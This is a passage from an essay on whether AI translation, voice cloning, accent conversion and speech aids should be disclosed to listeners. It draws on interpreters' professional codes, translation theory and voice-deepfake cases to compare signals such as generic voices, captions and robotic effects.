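The usual reply is that listeners have interests too. The landlord needs to know whether the tenant meant "I won't pay," but not why the tenant uses a device.

A speech aid usually protects that interest already, because its user can read the sentence, in a language they know, before the device speaks it. If the software suggests "I won't pay before the tenth", a tenant who meant "can't" can delete it. A tenant who knows no English can't check the wording this way when a call is translated into English. I think the right way to divide the cases is by whether the speaker can check the words before the listener hears them.

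 Speakers can reasonably keep private how they produced words they have approved, but that privacy can't cover words they never had a chance to approve. (The EU's AI Act has no exemption for speech aids as such, but its duty to mark synthetic output doesn't cover systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the input or its meaning.)

Checking takes effort, though. Weinberg and colleagues cite typing speeds of 12 to 18 words a minute for people who use speech aids, against 125 to 185 for ordinary speech, and in a fast conversation some users will give up some control to keep up. Weinberg himself once accepted a suggestion he hadn't planned to say, because it was accurate. He can use a full keyboard, but for someone who selects letters with their eyes, correcting a bad suggestion may take more effort than it is worth. If a program turns two selected words into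 a paragraph and speaks it at once, its user is in much the same position as the tenant on the translated call.

Many people writing in a second language read English better than they write it, so they can catch an invented promise but may miss a change of tone. They also have reasons not to disclose AI help. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) reviews evidence that people judge a writer's competence differently after learning about AI assistance. Mei, an academic writer in *Beyond the Human-AI Binaries* (2025), tried to conceal her use of AI because of the stigma, although she was confident that the ideas were her own.

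Many researchers are in Mei's position. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates that about 66 papers show traces of AI for every one that declares it. The traces are strongest in papers by non-native English speakers, and the declarations mostly mention grammar, clarity and language editing, which journals already allow. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) calls for disclosure standards that separate language help from intellectual authorship. A notice that said only "AI-assisted" would not distinguish Mei from someone who had a program write the whole paper.

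Not every student can risk an argument about AI with the people who decide whether they graduate, though openness can work for some. A Burmese doctoral student in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) told the examiners about using AI for English and defended it as a matter of access to publishing, which English dominates. Some of the examiners objected to any use of AI, but the student held out and now helps write the department's policy on disclosure.

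Leaving the decision entirely to speakers also has a drawback. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) found, using hypothetical cases, that readers were more likely than writers to think disclosure necessary. When the writer had used AI with little deliberate intention, readers thought disclosure more necessary and writers thought it less so. Writers may therefore be least inclined to mention AI in some of the cases where readers most want to know.

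### Changing an accent

Accent conversion changes a person's pronunciation but keeps their words and, as far as possible, their voice. *Non-autoregressive real-time Accent Conversion model with voice cloning* (2024) gives the usual reasons for it: native speakers may find a foreign accent harder to understand, trust the speaker less and discriminate against them.

Call centres are an important market for accent-changing software. Independent on Saturday's *Indian call centres are using AI to sound American* (2025) describes Kumar, an agent at Teleperformance, which uses the software on his speech and that of at least 42,000 other Indian agents. "Now the customer doesn't know where I am located," he said, and he seemed glad of it. Teleperformance's deputy chief executive makes a version of the presence argument in Language Log's *A new voice morphing application*, claiming that neutralising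 an accent "creates more intimacy". In Canadian HR Reporter's *'The goal is not to erase accents'*, one maker denies that the software hides anything and says it only makes the conversation clearer.

A notice would defeat much of the purpose of accent conversion. A customer who hears "AI is softening this agent's accent" learns that the agent has an accent, and a prejudiced customer can act on that. The customer's interest in knowing is also fairly weak. If the software works as its makers describe, it doesn't change the agent's words, and where an agent grew up seldom matters to the customer's query. The case for leaving accent conversion unmarked is therefore stronger than the case for leaving translation unmarked, but companies don't always keep the two separate. Sanas (2026), a maker of accent software, now sells both on one platform, which it has opened to developers and small businesses.

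Voice cloning can change a speaker's accent even when nobody asks for it. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used three commercial systems to clone the voices of 20 Mandarin speakers with heavy regional accents and 20 with a standard accent. They analysed ratings from 67 native listeners, excluding anyone from the same dialect region as the accented speakers. Listeners found the clones easier to understand than the originals, and the gain was larger for accented speech. But they also thought the accented speakers' clones sounded less like the originals than the standard speakers' clones did, although this difference was not reliable for one of the three systems.

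Cloning probably improves clarity by weakening the accent. Part of the gain may instead come from differences in the recordings, since the accented ones came from a collection of conversations and the standard ones from a collection made for speech synthesis. Still, the finding complicates the claim that speakers should decide. Someone who picks "my own voice" in a settings menu may get a more standard version of it, and automatic measures of voice similarity might not reveal this. After Yang and colleagues allowed for how much each speaker's recordings varied, those measures showed no difference between accented and standard speakers.

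Critics object to accent conversion even when it works and the speaker agrees to it. Sanas, which makes such software, presents it as protection from bias, and its founder, Sharath Keshava Narayana, has asked, "Why isn't it a beautiful thing?", The Conversation reports. The UCLA Initiative to Study Hate worries that the software makes workers assimilate in response to customers' bias. In *Accentism for profit?*, the linguists Babel and Cardoso (2026) call its use on agents for the Canadian company Telus discriminatory and a "morally dubious misrepresentation of identity" to customers. Customers who never hear an Indian accent from a competent agent also have less chance to get used to one.

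Similar worries arise when software makes people sound or write more like the majority. *Unheard in the Digital Age* (2026) describes how people who stutter wear themselves out trying to sound fluent, and warns that this masking reinforces the idea that only fluent voices are valid. Scholars quoted in *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026) say that language models favour a dominant standard English, often American, and ignore regional varieties.

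These critics are probably right about the wider effect, but it's hard to ask Kumar to put up with abuse so that customers might become more tolerant. A notice wouldn't answer their objection either, because it would expose agents to the same prejudice while the software went on changing their voices. It would be better to object to the employer's control over the software. Teleperformance introduced it at Kumar's office, and he may have had little say. *Plural Voices* reports a survey of 313 service workers in the Philippines. The sample isn't representative, but the results suggest that people in voice work feel pressure to sound neutral and that few workers know how to challenge decisions made with AI. The paper recommends that workers control the default settings for their own voices. An agent could then use the software with an abusive caller and turn it off for everyone else.

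## How interpreters announce themselves and then speak as the person

A tenant who knows no English can't check a human interpreter's English any better than a machine's. Professional interpreters have therefore had to work out how to present words the speaker can't approve, and in most settings they follow much the same practice. They make clear at the start that they are interpreting. After that, they say "I" for whoever is speaking and call themselves "the interpreter" when they need to speak for themselves.

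On the tenant's call, the interpreter might first tell both sides, each in their own language, "I'm the interpreter and I'll translate everything you say". When the tenant speaks, the interpreter tells the landlord, "I can't pay before the tenth". If a crackle on the line hides the date, the interpreter tells the landlord, "The interpreter didn't catch the date and is asking for it again", and asks the tenant in Portuguese.

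Listeners therefore get one notice that covers the whole conversation, and another whenever the interpreter stops interpreting. The translated sentences themselves are not marked. This puts interpreters between people who would leave mediation unmarked and people who want listeners to perceive it all the time.

### What the codes require

Courts have the most explicit rules. NAJIT's *Direct Speech in Legal Settings*, a 2004 position paper from the US association of court interpreters, quotes the association's code of ethics: "Court interpreters are to use the same grammatical person as the speaker". When a witness gives his name, the interpreter says "My name is John Doe", not "His name is John Doe". Xu (2024) reports in *Interpreters’ choice of style in interpreted lawyer-client interviews* that the Australian code has the same rule.

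NAJIT tells interpreters to say "The interpreter didn't hear the question", because "I didn't hear the question" could come from the witness. Under Washington Courts' *Standards of Practice and Ethics for Washington State Judiciary Interpreters* (2021), an interpreter who misspeaks says "interpreter correction" before correcting the mistake, so that the record doesn't attribute it to the witness. People who talk to the interpreter also have to make clear whom they are addressing. If a judge says "Would you raise your voice?", the interpreter has to translate it, and the witness will start speaking louder. NAJIT advises judges to say "Would the interpreter raise his voice?" instead.

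NCIHC's *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005), which apply across the United States, tell interpreters to let both sides know that they will interpret everything. An interpreter might tell a doctor that "everything you say will be repeated to the patient". This warning may deter the doctor from muttering something to a nurse. For the interpreter's own remarks, NCIHC suggests "I, the interpreter, did not understand", which keeps the "I" but makes clear that it refers to the interpreter. CHIA (2017), the California association of healthcare interpreters, suggests "the interpreter would like to say".

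Both medical associations call the principle behind this transparency. For CHIA, it means that both sides can always tell whose words they are hearing and what the interpreter is up to. (The term is confusing, since a transparent window is one that people look straight through. Interpreters mean nearly the opposite.)

At conferences, it is mostly the setting that shows listeners an interpreter is at work. The *Glossary* of AIIC, the international association of conference interpreters, describes interpreters working in a booth with a clear view of the meeting, taking notes in the same room as the speaker, or sitting next to a listener and whispering. Under AIIC's *Code of professional ethics*, members at a conference "shall not perform any other duties except that of conference interpreter".

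Sign-language interpreters once avoided interacting as themselves in any way. *Lessons from American Sign Language–English Interpreting* (2023) describes a more flexible approach, in which interpreters decide for each job how to introduce themselves and explain what people should expect. Hearing people are unlikely to confuse the interpreter with the deaf person, because they watch the deaf person sign and hear somebody else's voice.

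### Why interpreters say "I"

Reported speech can make pronouns ambiguous. In NAJIT's example, a lawyer tells the interpreter to ask a witness whether she went to Mrs Smith's house, and then says, "Was she with anyone?" The interpreter can't tell whether "she" is the witness or Mrs Smith and has to interrupt the questioning to find out.

Reported speech also changes how a statement sounds. "I didn't do it. I swear to God I didn't" becomes less forceful as "He says he didn't do it. He swears to God he didn't." In English, "he says" can also hint that the person reporting the statement doubts it, which could hurt a tenant who has a good reason for paying late.

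In court, the pronoun can affect whose statement it is. If the interpreter announces "He says he's guilty, Your Honor", the record contains the interpreter's conclusion and not the defendant's plea, and NAJIT reports that a number of guilty pleas have come undone this way. First-person interpreting also appeals to lawyers because second-hand information counts as hearsay, as Xu explains. (The courts' "language conduit" doctrine deals with the same worry.)

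Another reason to avoid reported speech is that, according to NAJIT, it draws people's attention to the interpreter, so they stop looking at each other and start asking the interpreter for comments. Garcia Beyaert et al.'s (2015) standards for community interpreters include first-person speech among the strategies that support "communicative autonomy", meaning that both sides stay responsible for their own dialogue. An interpreter with a master's degree in the subject also told Xu that speaking in the first person meant she didn't have to think about changing the verbs.

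Not all of this applies to software, which can easily change verbs. But muddled pronouns, a hint of disbelief, and doubt about who has committed to what would affect the landlord whether a person or a program translated. NAJIT supports its case with examples and court rulings and reports no experiments, though the difference between "I swear" and "he swears" is easy to hear.

Because interpreters speak as "I", they accept strict limits on changing the person's words. Washington Courts tell them not to turn "No" into "No, Your Honor", or "Uh-huh" into "Yes". A witness who says "I, I, I didn't see it" should sound just as hesitant in English. Interpreters don't convert metres into feet, and they don't add "a.m." to "at seven", even if they know from earlier testimony that it was morning. According to the manual, their job doesn't include making anyone "sound more articulate, polite, or logical".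 The polishing system, with its apology and promise, would break all three parts of that rule.

Interpreters also ask when they lack information they need to translate. The English word "nurse" doesn't specify the person's sex, but Russian requires it, so the interpreter has to find out before translating. If interpreters can't hear whether a lawyer said "did" or "did not", then according to the manual they should ask for clarification and never guess.

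### Interpreters at work

Interpreters don't always follow the codes in practice. Between March and November 2016, Xu sat in on 20 lawyer-client interviews at the Legal Aid Commission of New South Wales. She couldn't record them, so she took notes by hand, and she also interviewed 12 interpreters about their work. The 20 sessions involved 16 interpreters and 11 languages other than English. Of the 16 interpreters she observed, 12 said "I" for the client, with occasional lapses, and the other four always used the third person.

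Xu links the difference to training. Five of the six interpreters with formal training used the first person, and the exception had trained 15 years earlier. But six of the nine untrained interpreters used it too (one interpreter didn't disclose any qualifications). In groups this small, the gap could easily be due to chance.

The interpreters' own explanations are better evidence for her view. She interviewed two of the four who always used the third person, and neither realised that they were breaking a rule. A Tamil interpreter had followed the lawyers and clients, who kept saying things like "Can you ask them". A Russian interpreter described her role as "just a machine", although she was one of the few people in the study who didn't relay the client's words in the first person.

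Some lapses into the third person helped. When a client and her husband answered a question at the same time, their interpreter told the lawyer "We live in Ermington… Her husband said it is far away". Without the switch to "her husband said", the lawyer couldn't have known who had said what.

Later in the same interview, the couple talked between themselves in Arabic, and the interpreter told the lawyer "I don't think she knows the area". Until then "I" had meant the client, but here it meant the interpreter. The lawyer could probably work this out from "she", but was never told what the couple had said.

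In another interview, a client described violence by her husband. She was upset and her account was confused. The lawyer told the interpreter, "I'm sorry. I didn't understand what she said". The interpreter answered the lawyer himself: "She travelled between places. She also mentioned an AVO" (a court order for protection against violence). Because he didn't pass the lawyer's comment on to the client, she lost her chance to explain. He later told Xu that when people "don't speak logically" he forms the sentences for them.

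This is a human version of the polishing system. Because the interpreter said "she", the lawyer could at least tell that this was a summary. If the interpreter had tidied up the story and told it in the first person, the lawyer would have taken it for the client's own account, and might have relied on its order and wording in her visa application.

When an interpreter uses reported speech, the lawyer can also start referring to the client in the third person. Another client of the same interpreter wanted to read out a script she had prepared, and he told the lawyer "She said she's got a transcript for the interview". The lawyer had spoken to the client directly until then, but now she replied "I ask the questions. She answers my questions". NAJIT fears this effect, though Xu points out that the lawyer may also have wanted to avoid rebuking the client to her face.

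Bot (2005) concluded that such switches are less of a problem than people generally assume. All three interpreters in the psychotherapy sessions described earlier made them. Adding "he says" showed who was talking and helped people take turns, and it didn't seem to alienate therapist or patient.

Bot's result suggests that an occasional "he says" need not spoil a conversation, but three interpreters are too few to settle the matter, and a therapist who sees a patient repeatedly may tolerate things that a court reporter can't. Xu quotes a stronger objection from Bot, which is that interpreters add "he says" to stress that they are only passing on a message, even though the speaker didn't say those words.

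Even interpreters who stay in the first person often change "I" to "we" in political institutions. *Speaking in the first-person singular or plural* compared 33 possible influences across 2,438 first-person cases. The demands of processing language explained these shifts better than identification with the institution, which some researchers had seen in them. Interpreters tended to produce "we" as part of ready-made chunks of language when the material was complex or when the speaker had left out the subject of the sentence. Identification with the institution explained little once the analysis took all the influences into account.

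So an interpreter can get the "I" wrong without meaning to. Software could make the same mistake with languages that often drop the subject. The mistake is less likely in Portuguese, where the ending of *consigo* ("I can") shows that the subject is "I", than in Japanese, where verbs have no such ending. If a Japanese-speaking tenant leaves out the subject and the software produces "We can't pay before the tenth", the landlord may conclude that somebody else is living in the flat.

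### The neutral conduit

Saying "I" for other people encourages a picture of the interpreter as a pipe through which messages pass unchanged. NAJIT uses the word "conduit" and calls the interpreter "not a narrator but a repeater". CHIA traces the image to the linguist Michael Reddy, who compared this view of communication to logs that float down a sluice and arrive unchanged. CHIA rejects the image because words and concepts don't match one to one across languages and the interpreter is clearly present in the room.

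*Sign Language Interpreting* (1999), by the linguist Melanie Metzger, collects evidence against the view that interpreters are mere conduits. In one study, Cynthia Roy analysed a meeting between a student and a professor. When the two talked at once, the interpreter sometimes took control of the floor, sometimes held part of a message back for later, and sometimes interpreted neither of them. In another, Susan Berk-Seligson found that mock jurors' opinions of witnesses and lawyers were affected by whether the interpretation included politeness markers.

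Cecilia Wadensjö, whose work on interpreted interviews Metzger draws on heavily, found subtler changes. When one interviewee explained why he had left his home country, the interpreter omitted the dates he gave, apparently because the interviewer only wanted the reasons. Interpreters also didn't always translate remarks addressed to them, such as "Say what he says now". Wadensjö described interpreted conversation as a peculiar kind of three-party talk. She argued that anyone who calls an interpreter neutral has to specify towards whom or what.

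Metzger uses the term "interpreter's paradox" for the fact that interpreters take part in the conversations they give people access to. She also describes a deaf patient whose doctor was urging him to book surgery. The interpreter signed to him not to make the appointment yet, then advised him outside to get a second opinion. He turned out not to need the operation.

The patient had reason to be grateful, but the doctor, who presumably couldn't follow the signing, didn't know the interpreter had joined the conversation. NCIHC lets interpreters speak out to protect someone from serious harm, but it also requires them to tell everyone present when they act outside direct interpreting, which this interpreter did not do.

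Ozolins (2016), in *The myth of the myth of invisibility?*, replied that the codes never demanded invisibility. They require interpreters to convey completely what each party communicates, but don't forbid them to deal with a distressed patient, check that people have understood or ask for a rest. In his view, everything interpreters do can be defined without mentioning visibility. Skaaden (2019), in *Invisible or invincible*, makes the related point that people confuse the interpreter as a person with the function of interpreting.

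Ozolins seems right about the codes. NAJIT, NCIHC and Washington Courts all expect interpreters to speak up and supply wording for doing so. But much of the evidence against the conduit model concerns what interpreters do, whatever the codes require, and listeners can't detect some of it. The interviewer who never heard the dates couldn't have known that there were any. First-person speech makes such omissions harder to notice because the result sounds complete. The listener's only protection is the rule against omissions, which interpreters sometimes break.

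The profession has been moving away from the conduit role. *A conceptual and contemporary approach to the evolution of impartiality* describes four roles for community interpreters: conduit, clarifier, cultural broker and advocate, each more visible than the one before. Nuč and Pöllabauer (2021), in *In the Limelight*, point out that the title page of a United Nations handbook on training asylum interpreters quotes an untrained interpreter: "It is a fiction that I am neutral and invisible."

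The US code for medical interpreters is also under revision. NCIHC's *Introduction to the Revised Code* presents the draft as a basis for judging each situation rather than a set of rigid rules. Interpreters would get more discretion, and NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples* keeps "maintain transparency" as a standard. Transparency matters more when interpreters have more discretion, because listeners need to know when interpreters are acting on their own account.

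### What carries over to machines

Software can follow most of this practice. A program can announce itself in both languages and say "I" when speaking for the tenant, for the same reasons a human interpreter does. If the speech recogniser can't distinguish *dez* from *três*, the system could stop and ask for the date, as an interpreter would. Like a human interpreter, it can't take back a word it has already spoken. If it has said "won't" and then detects that the tenant meant "can't", it could say "Translation correction: can't, not won't" and carry on.

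A cloned voice makes this harder. If the system copies the tenant's voice and needs the landlord to repeat something, "I didn't catch that" would sound as if it came from the tenant. "The interpreter didn't catch that" would be clearer but very odd in the tenant's voice, and a landlord who had missed the opening notice might think the tenant was joking.

The obvious solution is to give the system a recognisably different voice for its own remarks. A human interpreter speaks for the tenant, the landlord and themselves in one voice, so the wording has to show who is speaking. A system that translates in clones of the speakers' voices and keeps a separate voice for itself could make this clearer than a human interpreter can, provided the landlord knows that the separate voice is the system's. It would be safer still if the system also called itself "the translation system".

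The bigger difference is in the sentences between those remarks, which a human interpreter can leave unmarked because the landlord normally sees, or at least hears, a second person. The interpreter is so visibly present that NAJIT has a rule for witnesses who compare someone to the interpreter. If a witness says that a man "was as tall as you are", the interpreter translates this and adds "indicating the interpreter" for the record.

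On the telephone, the interpreter is present only as a voice. Xu cites an earlier study she conducted with two colleagues, which found that remote interpreters may switch to reported speech to show whose words they are translating, because listeners lack visual cues. A landlord who hears a middle-aged woman say "I" for a young man will still remember that there is an interpreter. That reminder is lost when AI speaks the translation in a clone of the young man's voice, because the landlord doesn't hear a second person.

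Interpreters say "I" when speaking for someone else, but they introduce themselves first, usually have a different voice from the speaker's, and change how they refer to themselves when they say something of their own. Companies therefore can't cite interpreters to defend an unmarked voice clone. A generic voice with a notice at the start comes closest to what interpreters do. A clone would need something else to keep reminding the listener, such as an on-screen badge or the speaker's original words shown underneath.

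### What interpreters' organisations have said about AI

Interpreters' organisations have written more about whether AI can replace their members than about how it should introduce itself. In its social media campaign *M.A.S.T.E.R. the Message, not the Code*, AIIC calls AI "just a tool, not a replacement" for human interpreters' understanding and cultural sensitivity. AIIC's members compete with AI for work, so its opinion of their value isn't independent evidence.

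In a December 2025 account of a discussion about professional guidance, the Institute of Translation and Interpreting, a British body, left members to decide whether to use AI (ITI, 2025). It said members who use it need to understand it well enough to discuss its use and risks with clients. That is sensible, but the client is the person paying, so if a tenant hires a translator who uses AI, the tenant will find out but the landlord may not.

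In June, ITI (2026) reported a speaker's argument that clients who can't evaluate a translation can't be confident that it is accurate. He added that a professional translator or interpreter is liable for errors, but an AI agent isn't. This matters even if a program makes fewer mistakes than a person, because the landlord who heard "I won't pay" still needs someone to take responsibility for that mistake.

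NCIHC tells interpreters not to blame others for their errors and to correct an omission as soon as possible. A human interpreter who realises in the evening that they translated a tenant's "can't" as "won't" can ring the landlord to correct it. If the AI translation in Teams or Meet made the same mistake, the tenant would probably have to find out why the landlord was angry.

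## The case for keeping mediation perceptible throughout

When a tenant's speech is translated in a cloned voice, a landlord who has been arguing about the rent for twenty minutes may forget the opening notice and take every sentence as the tenant's own English. Some people conclude that listeners should be able to perceive throughout the conversation that a machine is translating. Translation scholars made a similar case about novels decades ago, and security experts have made one about talking machines more recently.

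### The translator nobody notices

In *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995), the American translator and scholar Lawrence Venuti gave the best-known argument against hiding a translation. He begins with another translator's view that "a good translation is like a pane of glass", which readers should notice only where it is scratched. Venuti thinks this transparency is an illusion that translators work hard to create. They choose current, standard English, smooth out the syntax and settle on one precise meaning, until the text seems to be the original. Readers complete the illusion by crediting the style to the foreign writer.

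Venuti collected British and American book reviews spanning about sixty years. The few reviewers who mentioned the translation usually praised it as "crisp" or "fluid", or criticised it as "wooden", and neglected its accuracy. In 2001 Penguin advertised a new translation of *Anna Karenina* without naming the translators, quoting a reviewer's remark that "It reads so naturally that you forget it is a translation".

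Venuti argues that the translator's invisibility hides their decisions, how far they have altered the text, and what was foreign about the original. Munday (2016), in a textbook, quotes his complaint that translating a text so that it reads like a home-grown one is "an ethnocentric reduction of the foreign text to receiving cultural values". Invisibility also hides the person doing the work, who gets little recognition and learns to regard going unnoticed as part of the job.

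The complaint about the worker depends on the translator being a person. Software has no career and doesn't need its name on a title page. (Translators whose work helped to train it might reasonably want credit, but a tone on the landlord's phone wouldn't give them any.)

The complaint about hidden decisions applies at least as well to machines. Like Venuti's reviewers, the landlord can judge whether the English is fluent but not whether it is accurate. If the polishing system adds an apology, the landlord will credit the tenant with good manners. The loss of foreignness may also matter more with software, because one company's model can determine how millions of people sound in English.

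Venuti's remedy is harder to transfer. He wanted translators to resist fluency so that readers could feel the foreign text in the wording. A resistant translation of the tenant's sentence might be "I don't manage to pay before the day ten". Wording like this would remind the landlord of the Portuguese in every sentence, but make the tenant sound clumsy while asking for more time. Freeth (2024), in *Beyond the Translator's Invisibility*, reports that scholars have criticised Venuti for being dogmatic about resistant translation even in literature. On a call, a different voice or a caption can give the landlord the same reminder without making the tenant's English clumsy.

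### Who answers for a translation

Anthony Pym, another translation scholar, calls himself a fan of Venuti's in the review article *Venuti's Visibility*, but his own work is more about responsibility. In *The translator as non-author, and I am sorry about that* (2011), he argues that translators adopt an "alien I", a first person that refers to someone else, and so don't have to answer for their words as an author does.

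Mossop explains in the review *Pym, Anthony (2012). On translator ethics* that Pym thinks translators aren't committed to the message, but are still responsible for agreeing to translate it, and so for the effects of spreading it. Mossop couldn't see how this would work in practice, and Pym concedes that some translators can't afford to turn work down.

On Pym's account, the tenant in the call would answer for paying late, and a human interpreter would answer for taking the job and representing the tenant properly. Pym thinks translators become professionals when outsiders trust them to take this responsibility. Software can't agree or refuse to translate, so the responsibility must fall on people, presumably the company that offers the service and whoever turned it on. Pym expected professionals to spend more of their time approving machine output, and Mossop adds that their approval would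 create trust, but nobody has time to approve output during a live call.

Venuti and Pym therefore give different reasons for a signal. Almost any lasting signal would meet Venuti's concern by reminding the landlord that the English is a translation of what the tenant said. For Pym's purposes, the landlord also needs to know who is responsible for the translation, and a caption can name the company in a way that a generic voice or a tone can't.

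### When a translation sounds like a forgery

Suppose a tenant who speaks no English regularly calls a landlord through AI translation that reproduces the tenant's voice, with no signal of mediation. Later, a caller with the same voice asks in English for the deposit to go to a new bank account. Before such translation, a landlord who knew that the tenant spoke no English would have had a good reason to hang up. Now the landlord is used to hearing that voice in English, so the reason is gone. Listening more carefully may not help, since people often can't tell a good clone from a real voice.

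An early public dispute about disclosing machine mediation arose in New York in October 2023, when then-mayor Eric Adams revealed that his office had been making automated calls in a copy of his voice. Izaguirre (2023), in *Eric Adams’ revelation that he uses AI to speak in Mandarin*, reported that the calls advertised city hiring events in languages such as Mandarin and Yiddish, without disclosing that Adams spoke only English or that the calls were AI-generated. Adams said people kept stopping him in the street to say "I didn't know you speak Mandarin".

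Albert Fox Cahn, who ran a watchdog called the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, said, "The mayor is making deep fakes of himself." Cahn agreed that the city needed announcements in all its residents' languages, but he objected to convincing people that the mayor spoke them. His group then made a parody in which Mayor Adams greeted New Yorkers in Klingon and an Elvish language. The parody took about ten minutes and $50 to make, using audio from the mayor's podcast, according to the New York Times report quoted at length in Language Log's *More AI shenanigans*.

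Adams answered that he had to speak to people in languages they understood, and most commenters on Language Log took his side. One asked how the calls differed from a mayor reading out a phonetic transcription. Another thought "deepfake" was the wrong word because Adams had consented.

Adams's consent means that nobody wronged him, but it doesn't help a Mandarin speaker decide whether the next call in his voice is genuine. The comparison with phonetic reading isn't quite right either, because a mayor sounding out Mandarin syllables would almost certainly sound to listeners like someone who doesn't speak the language. A third reader defended Adams for fully disclosing the use of AI, but Adams told reporters, not the people who answered the phone. The false impression that he spoke their languages could also have been useful to him, since more than 1.5 million New Yorkers speak Spanish at home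 and his two predecessors had studied it.

By 2025, AI translations of speeches by Captain Ibrahim Traoré, the military ruler of Burkina Faso, were circulating alongside outright forgeries. Traoré mainly speaks French and Dioula, although DUBAWA's *Traore’s video addressing African youth after Uganda election, AI-generated* notes that he has some English. On 22 August 2025 he gave a speech in French at a national event for schools. A Facebook video with more than 100,000 views then showed him delivering it in fluent English, and many users thought it was the original.

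DUBAWA, a West African fact-checking organisation, compared the two versions in *Misleading! AI-dubbed video misrepresents Traoré’s original speech*. It found that the English version used a synthetic voice, altered his lip movements and changed the content. Traoré had spoken broadly about education, patriotism and science. The English version attacked foreign influence more sharply and asked whether Africans had become "dumber". It altered his speech roughly as the polishing system alters the tenant's, but made him sound harsher.

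Other English speeches by Traoré were complete inventions. In *The Viral “Speech” by the Leader of the Military Junta*, Ćosić (2025) found that a video of Traoré's supposed address to the United Nations used footage of his meeting with Vladimir Putin in May 2025. The Kremlin's YouTube channel had published the meeting dubbed into English, so viewers could find the same footage with a translation or with a fabricated speech. In March 2026 another fake showed Traoré giving a "final warning" to Nigeria's president (PRNigeria, *Did Burkina Faso’s Leader Traoré Threaten President Tinubu Over Alleged U.S. Espionage*, 2026). It spread shortly after Nigeria confirmed the arrival of American military personnel.

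A video of Traoré speaking English isn't necessarily a forgery. DUBAWA's *TikTok audio featuring Trump, Traoré commenting on Africa’s independence, AI-generated* points out that many of his English videos are AI translations of things he said in French or Dioula. West Africa Weekly's *BBC Journalist Spreads Misinformation*, a fiercely partisan article, accuses a journalist of dismissing a real speech from May 2024 as fake after people shared an AI translation in a voice matched to the speaker's. If that account is right, a clear signal of translation could have protected the speaker from being disbelieved.

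### Would forgers use the signal?

People who fake someone's voice to deceive have no reason to mark it as machine-made. Schneier and Raghavan (2025), in *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, want every talking AI to have an audibly robotic voice, and they expect most AI speech to come from major companies' popular services. If those companies adopted the signal, a landlord who heard an unmarked voice speaking a language its owner doesn't know would again have reason to suspect a fake and hang up. This works only if nearly all honest translations carry the signal, because otherwise an unmarked voice could easily be an honest translation.

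Forgers could also copy the signal. A generic voice that says "translated from Portuguese" and then asks for the deposit is easier to make than a clone of the tenant's voice. So a persistent signal can stop listeners from treating a familiar voice as proof of identity, but it can't prove that a translation is genuine.

Fact-checkers relied heavily on originals to expose these videos. DUBAWA had the French recording of the school speech, and Ćosić had the footage of the meeting with Putin. Full Fact's *Clip of Pope Leo XIV addressing Burkina Faso leader is fake* compared the fake audio addressed to Traoré, which had been put over a real speech by Pope Leo, with the Vatican's official English transcript of that speech. This is a reason to prefer signals that keep the original speech available to the listener.

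The videos also show how a notice that appears in only one place can fail. Full Fact's *Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake* (2025) examined an invented speech more than 25 minutes long. One copy on Facebook had 626,000 likes. The earliest version it found was on YouTube, where the description called the video "entirely fictional". Someone who copies a video to another site can easily leave out its description. HumAngle's *The Deepfakes Moving Africa Carry European Fingerprints* found that even on YouTube, such a description had little effect on the thousands of people who commented on a similar video.

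Some viewers knew the speeches were fake and didn't mind. One wrote, "If this is AI, then let AI lead us," under another fake speech, which more than 26 million people had watched and shared, according to New Lines Magazine's *Africa's AI Strongmen*. No signal will change the mind of someone who likes the message and doesn't care who said it, but a signal in the sound itself would at least reach the people who do care, even when they hear only a copied clip.

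### What the signals cost

Schneier and Raghavan want a signal that people can recognise in any language and from one second of audio. They propose a ring modulator, a device used in the mid-twentieth century to make actors' voices sound robotic. It multiplies the voice by a steady tone, which makes the voice sound metallic. Software can do this to streaming audio with practically no delay.

One reader of the essay objected that such voices are "grating". A bigger problem for translation is that Schneier and Raghavan were mainly thinking of machines that talk to people, whereas the tenant is a person who would have to ask for more time in a robot's voice. The effect would be worse still for someone who uses a speech-generating device, such as the Argentine broadcaster who speaks through the stock voice "Rodrigo". He would lose the voice his friends know him by, although he chose every word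 himself.

A generic synthetic voice is a relatively gentle way to signal mediation throughout a conversation. It adds no delay, because the system has to synthesise speech anyway, and it takes no extra attention once listeners know whose words they are hearing. A listener who has never met the speaker may mistake it for the speaker's own voice, so it works better with a notice at the start or with the original speech audible underneath.

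The landlord has to concentrate harder when the original speech is also playing, because they have to follow one voice while another is talking. The Which? testers who heard a person and Siri at the same time found this distracting. Turning the original down as soon as the translation starts would help. On a live call, the original also fills delays that a generic voice would leave silent. If the translation begins two seconds late, the landlord hears the tenant answering in Portuguese and won't mistake the gap for reluctance. The system could instead play the whole original before the translation, which would be easier to follow but would roughly double the length of every turn.

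A standing caption such as "Translated from Portuguese by AI" can be read at a glance and adds no time to the speech. It can also name the company responsible. But somebody holding a phone to their ear can't see it, and anyone who reposts a clip can crop it out.

A recurring tone is probably the worst option. A half-second tone before every turn would add twenty seconds to a call with forty turns and delay each answer. Playing the tone underneath the translation would avoid the delay, but it might cover the end of "can't", so that the landlord hears "can".

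| Signal | Demand on attention | Added delay | Survives in a copied audio clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic effect | Low, but tiring for some listeners | Almost none | Yes |
| Generic voice | Low | None | Yes, if the listener recognises it as generic |
| Original speech underneath | Moderate to high | None | Yes |
| Original speech first | Low, but needs patience | About the length of the original | Only if the clip includes it |
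| Standing caption | A glance | None | No |
| Tone before every turn | Low once learned | The length of the tone, every turn | Only if the clip includes it |

Pym's ethics offers a way to weigh these drawbacks. In Mossop's summary, Pym wants translation to help people cooperate, and thinks the effort put into it should be less than the benefit they expect. Two people arranging to hand over a parcel may reasonably do without the original speech. In a dispute over rent, hearing the original is worth a little distraction because it can let the listener catch a mistranslation, such as "won't" for "can't".

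### Getting used to the signal

One objection is that people stop noticing a signal that is always there. After ten minutes, the landlord may pay no more attention to the caption than to the clock in the corner of the screen.

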